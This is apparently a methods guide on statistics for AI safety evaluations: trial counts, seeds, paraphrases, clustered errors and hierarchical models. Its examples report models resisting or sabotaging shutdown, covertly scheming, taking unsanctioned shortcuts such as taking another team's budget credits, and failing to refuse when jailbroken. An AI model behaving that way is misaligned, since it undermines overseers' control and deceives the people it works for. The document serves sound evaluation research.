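Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the cost of reproducing their results at around $300. Spread over the 1,680 trials, that is about 18 cents each. At that price, the two conditions together would cost:

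| Rates to distinguish, 80% power | Total trials | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 870 | $155 |
| 1% and 2% | 4,640 | $830 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 47,000 | $8,400 |

The 18 cents is an average over ten models with very different prices, and it doesn't include the time people spend building environments or reading transcripts. Longer tasks cost more. Detecting a doubling from 5% is cheap for almost anyone, and detecting a doubling from 1% is affordable for many research groups. For a doubling from 0.1%, the cost begins to limit who can run the experiment.

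A tight budget forces a choice between many conditions and many trials in each. *Instrumental Choices* spread its trials over eight variants, which was a reasonable way to find out where shortcuts occur, but the researchers acknowledge that low base rates and few repetitions limit its statistical power. Detecting a doubling of its 1.9% baseline rate would take about 1,200 independent trials per variant. At that size, all eight variants would cost about $1,700, while the baseline and critical-stakes variants alone would cost about $430. Running just those two would cost not much more than the original benchmark and be a far better test of whether higher stakes matter.

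Another way to save money is to test a safeguard where the behavior is common. Models took the shortcut in 17.6% of trials when the official procedure could not succeed. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 230 trials per condition ($80 in total), compared with about 2,440 per condition ($870 in total) for a halving of the baseline rate. The cheaper experiment shows only that the safeguard works when the procedure is blocked, and it might do less, or more, in ordinary conditions. That is usually an acceptable compromise for a first test of whether a safeguard has any effect.

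If researchers cannot run even the cheaper design, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the largest affordable experiment and using that figure to ask for more funding, or pooling resources with other groups. They also note that some methodologists consider underpowered trials acceptable because later researchers can combine the results. A small safety experiment can be useful in the same way if the researchers publish its event counts, exact prompts and scoring rule, whether or not the difference was significant.

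## Spread the trials over random seeds, paraphrases and scenarios

A team running 1,000 trials could run one prompt 1,000 times, or write 100 versions of it and run each ten times. If the model misbehaves equally often under both plans, the binomial formula gives both the same standard error. But the first plan estimates only the per-prompt rate, meaning the underlying rate for one exact prompt, while the second estimates how often the model misbehaves when people make the same request in different words, which is usually closer to what readers want to know.

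### Three things called a seed

A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator. Papers often report results "over five seeds", and the phrase can refer to any of three sources of randomness.

The sampling seed fixes the random choices a trained model makes as it writes. The temperature controls how random those choices are. At temperature 1, the model samples each word with exactly the probability it has calculated for that word, and lower temperatures favor the most probable words. The environment seed fixes details of the test, such as file names, dates or the order of the maths problems. The training seed fixes the model's initial parameters or the order of its training data, so a new training seed requires training a new model.

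| What changes between trials | What the average rate describes |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed only | One model's response to one exact prompt at one temperature |
| Sampling seed and wording | One model's response to a request, however people word it |
| Sampling seed and environment or scenario | One model's behavior in situations of that kind |
| Training seed as well | The models that a training method produces |

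Google DeepMind's 1,000 trials per condition belong in the first row. They are enough to support a claim about how Gemini 2.5 Pro responds to a particular prompt, and this claim doesn't require a second training run because it concerns only that model. But a claim that a training method reduces shutdown resistance concerns every model the method could produce, and a thousand trials of one model amount to a single observation of the method.

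### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word (greedy decoding). In principle, each prompt then has only one answer, so one run should be enough.

In practice the answer can still change. Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of the additions, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

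In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds at each. At temperature zero, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) differed among the five runs for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it differed for 13% to 24%. Some of the changes came from the scorer, which was also a language model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Larsen attributes at least nine of the 81 changes at temperature zero to the scorer alone.

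Despite these small variations, a hundred runs at temperature zero are close to a hundred copies of one trial, so confidence intervals that assume independent trials don't apply to them.

A single greedy answer also conceals how probable the other answers were. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with 313 plainly harmful requests. They collected one greedy answer to each, followed by 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

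| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so it doesn't estimate how often the models misbehave. A scorer that wrongly marked one answer in several thousand as harmful would also add some requests. But the table does show that a greedy answer reveals little, since a harmless one could come from a prompt with a harmful-answer rate of zero, 1% or 20%. If people will use the model at temperature 1, the experiment should sample each prompt repeatedly at that temperature.

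### Claims about training need several trained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a safety result depends on the particular training run. For each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering training text), they took three models that other researchers had trained from scratch with different seeds. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusal.

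The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse. The original training run accounted for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, so about half of the variance came from sources other than the data. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Each model in Chang and colleagues' study gave about 64,000 answers, so the binomial formula would give its average rate a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points. But when one model's rate was used to estimate the rate for its data recipe, the standard error was 3.44 points. Using three models from separate training runs reduced this to 1.99 points, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

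The training run mattered even more for which prompts worked. The most successful of 91 attack templates stayed the same in 67% of model pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new run of the original training. When the team retrained one model with the same seed on different hardware, its weak points resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a model with a different seed did. Publishing a training seed is therefore a poor substitute for publishing the model.

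These results all come from models with at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and from a common behavior. The size of the effect could be quite different for a behavior that a large model shows 1% of the time.

Later stages of training also add variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave two small open models further training on harmless instructions, with five seeds per setting, and then tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The extra training made the models more harmful in every setting, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

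Sometimes the seed determines whether there seems to be an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. They would have counted two affected models with the first seed alone and five with the second, so a paper based on one seed would have made the count look more certain than it was. Three models showed a significant effect only with the second seed, but that doesn't prove that the two seeds affected them differently. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, misalignment rose by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the first seed and by 2.06 with the second, and only the second increase was significant.

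For rare behaviors, even small differences between seeds matter. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two training seeds for three versions of Qwen3 8B. The largest difference between seeds in the rate of unsafe answers was 2.3 percentage points. That is small relative to a rate of 40%, but it is larger than the effect of a safety method that lowers a rate from 3% to 1%. Two seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread, so three to five trained models per method is a more sensible minimum where the budget allows.

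### How far wording moves a rate

Researchers have known for years that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's test scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, cites an older study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes alone moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. The median is a better guide to a typical test than the extreme cases that get quoted. Both models are now very old, and the survey treats the results as a reason to test for the same problem in safety experiments, not as proof that it exists there.

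Angell and colleagues ran that test by asking xAI's Grok-3 model for 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version using importance sampling, a method for rates too low to count directly. Ordinary rewrites changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites.

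Estimates near one in a million are very imprecise, so a follow-up took 100 of the requests and directly sampled 100 answers to each original and each worst rewrite. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both comparisons use the worst of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the typical change. But they show that 100 clean trials of one wording are weak evidence that every other wording is safe.

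Some of the rewrites also changed the request. In one original, the user asks how to confront a neighbor over a parking space and beat him up without getting caught, and the rewrite leaves out the beating. Another rewrite drops the user's admission that a credit card dispute is a way to trick a shop. Angell and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally equivalent in meaning, which seems fair for most of their published examples. But when a rewrite is milder than the original, a model that answers it more often isn't being inconsistent.

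The same distinction applies to the shutdown experiments, where Google DeepMind's three opening messages gave Gemini different instructions and so are not paraphrases. Measuring the effect of wording there would require rewriting each message several times without changing what it tells the model to do. The closest evidence is that Palisade's own attempt at clear instructions worked less well in the same environment, so different sets of clear instructions evidently produce different rates.

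### Scenarios and their details

Changing the situation can affect the results as much as changing the instructions. As a control, the Google DeepMind team kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. A rate from the original scenario is therefore weak evidence about shutdown requests in general, even if it is based on many trials.

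Researchers can cover more situations by drawing the details at random for each trial. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, did this with 12 factors. Some were substantive, such as whether the model was under threat of replacement. Others should have been irrelevant, such as the scenario's date or the names of the tags around the model's reasoning. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments and used regression to separate the effects. Instructions to pursue a goal or to avoid misaligned actions had a large effect, while tag names had very little. Irrelevant filler text raised the rate of unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and lowered it in Meta's. A team with limited time should probably vary the instructions first, but cosmetic details may still affect the rate in some models.

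How researchers find their scenarios also affects the average. The first versions of the environments in *Propensity Inference* typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so the team altered them until some appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Suppose researchers take a scenario that includes a threat to the model, adjust it until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see the rate fall. The rate would probably have fallen after almost any change, because they had tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, the team tested each alteration on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They still caution that the results may not carry over to more natural settings.

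*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 400 scenarios in which an AI agent might scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal its users don't share. According to the paper, earlier scheming tests, including one by Hopman and colleagues (2026), had a few dozen scenarios at most. With more scenarios, the average depends much less on any one of them. But the set includes only scenarios in which at least one of four models schemed during a preliminary run. The five models then tested schemed in 22% to 32% of cases when they had no assigned long-term goal, hints or pressure, and these rates would have been lower without the filter. Three of the five had also been used for filtering, which may have raised their rates relative to the other two. Comparisons between conditions within the set, such as with and without a long-term goal, are easier to interpret than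 the rates themselves.

### The variance of an average over paraphrases

Suppose a team draws *m* paraphrases at random from all the reasonable ways to word a request, and runs each one *k* times. The average rate then varies for two reasons. Another draw would have produced different paraphrases, and another set of runs would have produced different answers to the same paraphrases. The two variances add:

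variance of the average = B/m + W/(mk)

*B*, the between-paraphrase variance, is the squared standard deviation of the per-prompt rates. *W*, the within-paraphrase variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over the paraphrases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests splits the variance the same way, with test questions in place of paraphrases.

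More runs of each paraphrase shrink only the second term. More paraphrases shrink both.

Take an average rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between paraphrases. Then:

1. B = 0.05² = 0.0025
2. B + W = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, since the two parts together make up the total variance of a single outcome
3. W = 0.0475 − 0.0025 = 0.045

With 10 paraphrases and 100 runs of each, the variance is 0.0025/10 + 0.045/1,000 = 0.000295, so the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. With 100 paraphrases and 10 runs of each, the first term falls to a tenth and the standard error is 0.8 points. The formula for 1,000 independent trials gives 0.7 points in both cases.

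With only 10 paraphrases, the standard error can't fall below 5/√10, or 1.6 points, even with a million runs of each.

BlueDot's standard error of 3.6 points applies only to the one prompt behind its 15% rate. If the rate varied across equally reasonable wordings of that prompt with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for the average rate across wordings would be 6.1 points. Running the same prompt 1,000 times would reduce it only to 5.1 points. The comparison with Palisade's rate is less affected by this problem because the replication reused Palisade's code.

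### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which here are the paraphrases:

ρ = B/(B + W)

In the example, the intraclass correlation is 0.0025/0.0475, or 0.053. The Princeton comment illustrates the extremes with two agents. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks and never on the others, which gives a correlation of 1. The other fails at random on 30% of its attempts at every task, which gives a correlation of 0. Their average scores are identical, but developers can investigate and fix a known list of tasks much more easily than failures that could happen anywhere. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, so the Princeton researchers run each task five times.

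To see what clustering costs, write the variance of the average with ρ in place of *B* and *W*. With V for the total variance B + W, B is ρV and W is (1 − ρ)V, so

B/m + W/(mk) = (V/(mk)) × (kρ + 1 − ρ) = (V/(mk)) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

V/(mk) is the variance that *mk* independent trials would have. The remaining factor, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective number of trials. These are the results for 1,000 trials in the example:

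| Paraphrases × runs of each | Standard error | Design effect | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 5.0 points | 53.6 | 19 |
| 10 × 100 | 1.7 points | 6.2 | 161 |
| 50 × 20 | 1.0 points | 2.0 | 500 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.8 points | 1.5 | 679 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.7 points | 1.0 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.053 between runs is enough to reduce 1,000 trials to the equivalent of 161 independent ones when each run is correlated with 99 others. Correlations for rare behaviors will often be this small, because most of the variance in a rare yes-or-no outcome is chance.

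The same arithmetic applies to scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* has 1,680 trials, 240 on each of only seven tasks. If trials of the same task had an intraclass correlation of just 0.02, the design effect would be 5.8, and the benchmark would provide about as much information about workplace tasks in general as 290 independent trials.

Plans for comparing two rates need the same adjustment. Distinguishing 5% from 10% with 80% power takes 435 independent trials per condition. If each condition uses its own paraphrases and the intraclass correlation is 0.053, it takes about 640 trials per condition at ten runs per paraphrase and about 2,700 at 100 runs. Using the same paraphrases in both conditions reduces these numbers if the wordings that raise the rate in one condition also raise it in the other.

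### How to divide the runs

If the only goal is to estimate the average rate, the best use of a fixed number of trials is to run every paraphrase once, as the table suggests. But running each paraphrase several times lets researchers estimate how much the rate differs between prompts, and it leaves fewer paraphrases to write and check.

If a new paraphrase costs as much as *c* runs, the number of runs per paraphrase that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

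k = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Runs in *Instrumental Choices* cost 18 cents on average. At that price, a paraphrase that takes $2 of someone's time to check costs as much as 11 runs. With an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.053, the best number is about 14 runs per paraphrase. A new scenario with its own files and tools might take $500 of work. At the same ρ, the formula gives about 220 runs per scenario, so it can be reasonable to use few scenarios with many runs each. The team should then divide each scenario's runs among several wordings.

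The formula needs a value for ρ, which usually has to come from a pilot. A pilot of 20 paraphrases with 20 runs each would give a rough estimate. Without a pilot, ten runs per paraphrase is a reasonable starting point when paraphrases are easy to produce.

### Choosing and checking paraphrases

The between-paraphrase term assumes that the paraphrases are a random sample from a larger population. If a researcher writes ten versions by hand and claims only to report the average over those ten, the term drops out. The standard error in the example is then 0.67 points for both 10 × 100 and 100 × 10. That figure is legitimate for the narrower claim, but the report has to state which claim the figure supports.

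The broader claim requires a defined population. Readers care about all the ways a user might phrase the request, but nobody has a list of these to sample from. The rewrites that a named model produces from a published instruction are a narrower population, but one that others can easily sample again. Requests from real user logs would be better than either, where a team has them. Rewrites from a single model probably resemble one another more than rewrites from many people would, which makes the measured spread too small. Using two or three models and some human writers reduces that risk.

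Checking that paraphrases keep the original meaning takes more care than generating them. For a shutdown prompt, a team could list the points that every version must contain: a shutdown may come, the model must allow it, and this takes priority over the maths problems. Someone then checks each paraphrase against the list and looks for anything added. The check should come before any trials, because a researcher who knows that one paraphrase produced all the sabotage will be tempted to find something wrong with it.

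### Reporting the spread and the worst wording

An average can hide a paraphrase that triggers the behavior much more often than the others. If nine paraphrases in ten have a rate of 3.3% and the tenth has a rate of 20%, the average is 5% and the standard deviation is 5 points, as in the example. Both figures are the same if half the paraphrases have a rate of 10% and the other half have a rate of zero. A reader who plans to deploy the model would want to know which of these distributions the paraphrases follow.

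If a tenth of the possible wordings are bad, ten paraphrases have a 65% chance of including at least one bad wording, and it takes 29 to reach a 95% chance.

The observed rates tend to be more spread out than the underlying ones because each includes some chance variation. With ten runs per paraphrase, the observed rates in the example would have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points, compared with a true value of 5. The correction is to calculate p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) for each paraphrase, average the results, and subtract that average from the variance of the observed rates. The square root of the remainder estimates the true spread. If the remainder is negative, the data show no detectable difference between paraphrases, though a small one may exist.

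The worst observed wording needs even more caution. Suppose 100 paraphrases all have an underlying rate of exactly 5%, and a team runs each ten times. In 69% of such experiments, at least one paraphrase will show the behavior in three or more of its ten runs, which a careless team would report as a rate of at least 30%. The team can avoid this error by running the worst few paraphrases again and reporting only the new trials, as Angell and colleagues did when they drew fresh answers to their worst rewrites.

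A result could then read: "Over 100 paraphrases with ten runs each, the model interfered in 5.0% of trials (standard error 0.8 points, allowing for differences between paraphrases; estimated standard deviation between paraphrases, 5 points). The worst paraphrase produced interference in 19 of 100 new runs." *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the decoding settings, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them. The same file should list each paraphrase with its own count, so that other researchers can calculate the spread and add their own wordings.

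## Compute the uncertainty when trials share a prompt, scenario or model

In *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 57 of 336 trials (17.0%), and the other eight models did so in 29 of 1,344 (2.2%). The gap is 14.8 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 11 to 18 points if it describes reruns of the same tests, and from 3 to 28 points if it describes other tasks and models of the same kind.

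### The tested conditions or a wider population

The first step is therefore to decide what the rate should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls the two options *benchmark accuracy*, which is a model's performance on exactly the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is its performance on all similar questions that could have been in the test.

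The same distinction works for safety tests, with prompts or scenarios in place of questions. Suppose a team runs *m* prompts *k* times each and averages the *m* observed rates. The two standard errors are

these prompts only: √(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1))/m

a wider population: (standard deviation of the m observed rates)/√m

The first formula sums over the prompts and requires at least two runs of each. Only the second formula includes the differences between prompts, so only it requires the prompts to be a random sample.

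NIST's summary of the report illustrates the difference using GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population of questions. Most evaluators treat the question scores as a simple random sample, which gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed test.

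One wording per condition, as in the BlueDot and Google DeepMind experiments, allows only the first kind of interval.

The rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published result for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but published only the number of prompts. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five such responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt would have let readers calculate the exact rate.

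### The Gemini gap, task by task

All ten models attempted the same seven tasks. These are the counts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published, grouped by task:

| Task | Two Gemini models, of 48 trials | Eight other models, of 192 trials | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud budget | 24 | 13 | 43.2 |
| Staged deployment | 15 | 4 | 29.2 |
| Training run facing termination | 5 | 1 | 9.9 |
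| Analyses on a machine about to close | 7 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Computing quota | 4 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Ledger audit | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Support handoff | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Each task has the same number of trials, so the overall gap of 14.8 points is the plain average of the last column.

If all 1,680 trials were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.1 points and the textbook interval would run from 10.7 to 18.9 points. Newcombe's method gives 11.1 to 19.2. The interval can be a little narrower if it describes only the tested conditions. Calculating the variance separately for each model on each task gives 11.2 to 18.4, and separating the eight variants as well would probably narrow it further.

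None of these intervals accounts for the differences in the last column. The Gemini models were far more likely than the others to take credits from another team's budget, but barely more likely to leave hidden notes for a later support shift. With seven other tasks, the average gap could easily have been 8 points or 25.

### Resampling whole tasks

The ordinary bootstrap draws single trials, which breaks up the tasks and hides the differences between them. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters instead. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues applied it to the Gemini gap as follows:

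1. Draw seven tasks at random from the seven, with replacement. Some tasks will usually appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep every trial of each drawn task, including all models, variants and repetitions, and count a task twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the gap between the two groups of models.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

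The resulting interval is 5.2 to 26.6 points, more than twice as wide as the one that assumes independent trials. Most of the extra width comes from the cloud-budget task, because about 34% of the resamples leave it out and about 7% include it three or more times.

In a second analysis, the researchers also resampled the models within each group, which widened the interval to 3.4 to 28.4. It widened even though the two Gemini models had almost the same total (29 and 28 cases), because their cases were distributed differently across tasks. Of the 29 cases from Gemini 3 Flash, 26 came from the budget and deployment tasks, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro were spread more evenly. A resample that contains Flash twice therefore depends more heavily on which tasks are drawn.

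| What the gap describes | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks and models, run again | Variance within each model and task | 11.2 to 18.4 |
| Other tasks like these, same ten models | Resample tasks | 5.2 to 26.6 |
| Other tasks and other models like these | Resample tasks and models | 3.4 to 28.4 |

The researchers also recomputed the gap with one task left out at a time. It ranged from 10.1 points without the budget task to 17.0 without the support handoff. This checks whether a single task produced the whole result. The range is not an uncertainty interval, because the versions share most of their data.

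### What seven tasks cannot support

The gap is positive in all seven tasks, and the smallest is 1.6 points. No resample of tasks could have produced an average gap below that, so the interval of 5.2 to 26.6 was certain to exclude zero. This makes its lower end weaker evidence than it appears to be.

A simpler argument uses only the direction of the gaps. If the two groups of models were equally prone to shortcuts, the gap on each task would be about equally likely to go either way, and all seven would go the same way about one time in 64 (p = 0.016). This is reasonable evidence that the difference extends beyond these tasks, but the p-value is probably too small, because the two Gemini models seem to have drawn attention for their high rates.

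The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The bootstrap resamples only these seven tasks, so applying the interval to "workplace tasks" in general assumes that other designers would have written a similar mixture.

Claims about the Gemini family are even weaker, because resampling two models can only produce Flash twice, Pro twice, or one of each. This provides almost no information about a third Gemini model. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their small, selected panel limits inference about model families, and they describe both bootstrap results as sensitivity analyses of the observed contrast.

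The same limitation applies to results with no shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 24 trials of each of the seven tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample, applying the one-sided formula for zero events to tasks instead of trials gives an upper limit of 35% on the share of similar tasks where 24 trials would reveal a shortcut.

### The clustered standard error

There is also a formula that does without resampling. Bowyer and colleagues give the version that Miller recommends for tests with related questions:

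SE = √(SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂))

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *N* is the number of trials, and each *y* is 1 if the trial showed the behavior and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same cluster. A pair adds to the variance when both results are on the same side of the average and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. If trials in a cluster are no more alike than any others, these contributions roughly cancel.

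Nobody needs to work through the pairs. To a very close approximation, the formula reduces to

SE = √(Σ (events in the cluster − expected events)²)/N

where the expected number is the overall rate times the number of trials in the cluster. For the overall shortcut rate in *Instrumental Choices*, 5.1% of 240 trials is 12.3 events per task. The observed counts are 37, 19, 17, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Adding up the squared differences, taking the square root and dividing by 1,680 gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The formula for independent trials gives 0.54.

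This corresponds to a design effect of about 12.5, an intraclass correlation of about 0.05 and an effective number of trials of about 135, although seven tasks give only a rough estimate of all three. An interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of 5.1% runs from 1.4% to 8.8%, but symmetric intervals are unreliable near zero. Wilson's formula, with the same rate and 135 trials, gives 2.5% to 10.2% and is a better choice when the behavior is rare.

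Both groups attempted the same tasks, so the calculation for the Gemini gap has to use the seven per-task differences. The clustered standard error is 5.4 points, which gives an interval of 4.2 to 25.5 points, close to the interval from resampling tasks.

The cluster should match how the researchers built the experiment. If they chose scenarios and then wrote several prompts for each, the scenario is the cluster, because replacing a scenario would have replaced all of its prompts. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, some of the 11 environments were variations on the same scenario, so the study has fewer than 11 clusters for a claim about scenarios in general.

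### Why few clusters give false confidence

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the data, and they tend to underestimate it when there are only a few. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters. According to the paper, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

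Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the failure on real test results. One of the two main datasets consisted of school maths problems, generated from templates by changing the details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates, and checked how often each 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set:

| Templates × problems from each | Treating problems as independent | Cluster bootstrap |
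|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap does much better in the last two rows, but with ten templates its intervals still miss the true rate three times as often as they should.

The other dataset was SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories. With 40 tasks drawn from eight repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91%. It fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and zero with one. When there is only one cluster, every resample is identical, so the interval shrinks to a point. Ignoring the clustering gave 83% coverage with one repository. A cluster correction can therefore be worse than no correction when there are only one or two clusters.

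Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations. They gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the model's overall rate, and generated yes-or-no results from those rates. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage in small datasets. The textbook interval had the wrong coverage in both its ordinary and clustered versions.

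Their simulation has stronger correlation within clusters than most tests of rare behaviors. The distribution they used implies an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, compared with roughly 0.05 between the tasks in *Instrumental Choices*. As in their simulations of independent trials, few of the overall rates were low. Their result is good evidence that the clustered formula fails in small samples, but it doesn't show how badly the formula fails at a rate of 2%.

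To correct for having few clusters, statisticians multiply the clustered standard error by √(m/(m − 1)), where *m* is the number of clusters, and replace 1.96 with a larger number from the *t* distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error itself. For seven clusters that number is 2.45, and the interval for the Gemini gap becomes 0.4 to 29.2 points, with a p-value of 0.045. This is probably the most reliable of the simple intervals, but it assumes that gaps between tasks follow a bell curve, and two large gaps with five small ones don't look much like one.

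Another remedy is to take the intraclass correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from separate pilot data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For the ten-template case, the pilot gave a correlation of 0.74, so the interval became √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times as wide. Coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98% for the maths problems and to 94% or 95% for the programming tasks, even with a single repository.

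A safety team with 100 trials of one new workplace task could do the same with the correlation of 0.05 from *Instrumental Choices*, which would make its standard error about 2.4 times as large. That requires the new task to resemble the old ones, a stronger assumption than Qiu needed, since Qiu's pilot and final results came from the same benchmarks. The method also did worse when the score was whether a model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage falling to 76% in the ten-template case. Safety tests that count a prompt as unsafe if any of several answers is harmful use the same kind of score.

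### A hierarchical logistic model

Clustered standard errors adjust an interval after the fact. A hierarchical model describes how the clustering arises. For *n* trials of prompt *j* in scenario *i*, a simple version is

events in n trials ~ Binomial(n, pᵢⱼ)

ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + sᵢ + wᵢⱼ

sᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_s)

wᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ_w)

The sign ~ means "follows this distribution". The left side of the second line is the log-odds of the behavior. Log-odds can take any value, and every value converts to a rate between 0% and 100%. A rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the rate to 12.5%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 1.9%.

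The overall level is μ. The term *s* raises or lowers every prompt in a scenario by the same amount, and *w* does the same for a single prompt. Statisticians call these terms random effects because the model treats the tested scenarios and prompts as draws from a population. The standard deviations σ_s and σ_w describe how much scenarios and prompts differ, and the software estimates them along with the other parameters.

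To compare the Gemini models with the others, one adds a term for the difference:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + sᵢ + wᵢⱼ + (β + bᵢ) × G

where *G* is 1 for a Gemini model and 0 for any other. The average difference is β, and *b* lets it vary from one task to the next. Leaving out *b* would assume that the difference is the same everywhere, and the interval for β would then be too narrow for a claim about new tasks. A full analysis would also need a random effect for each model.

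Log-odds suit this comparison well. The gap between the groups ranges from 1.6 to 43 percentage points across tasks. In the five tasks where both groups took at least one shortcut, the odds ratio ranges only from about 3 to 22, and much of that variation is chance. Some of the apparent disagreement between tasks arises because a rate as low as 0.5% is unlikely to differ from the other group's rate by 40 points.

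*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that omitting a term from the analysis can distort the standard error. It compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect only for subject, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, because some questions were hard for every model and the first analysis had treated that shared difficulty as noise.

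### Partial pooling

A model with random effects estimates each cluster partly from its own trials and partly from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the version that Bowyer and colleagues used, where cluster rates follow a beta distribution instead of a bell curve in log-odds. If the overall rate is θ, the estimate for a cluster with *x* events in *n* trials is

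(x + dθ)/(n + d)

It is as if each cluster came with *d* extra trials at the average rate. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so the more alike the clusters are, the more imaginary trials each one receives. With an overall rate of 5%, the estimates are:

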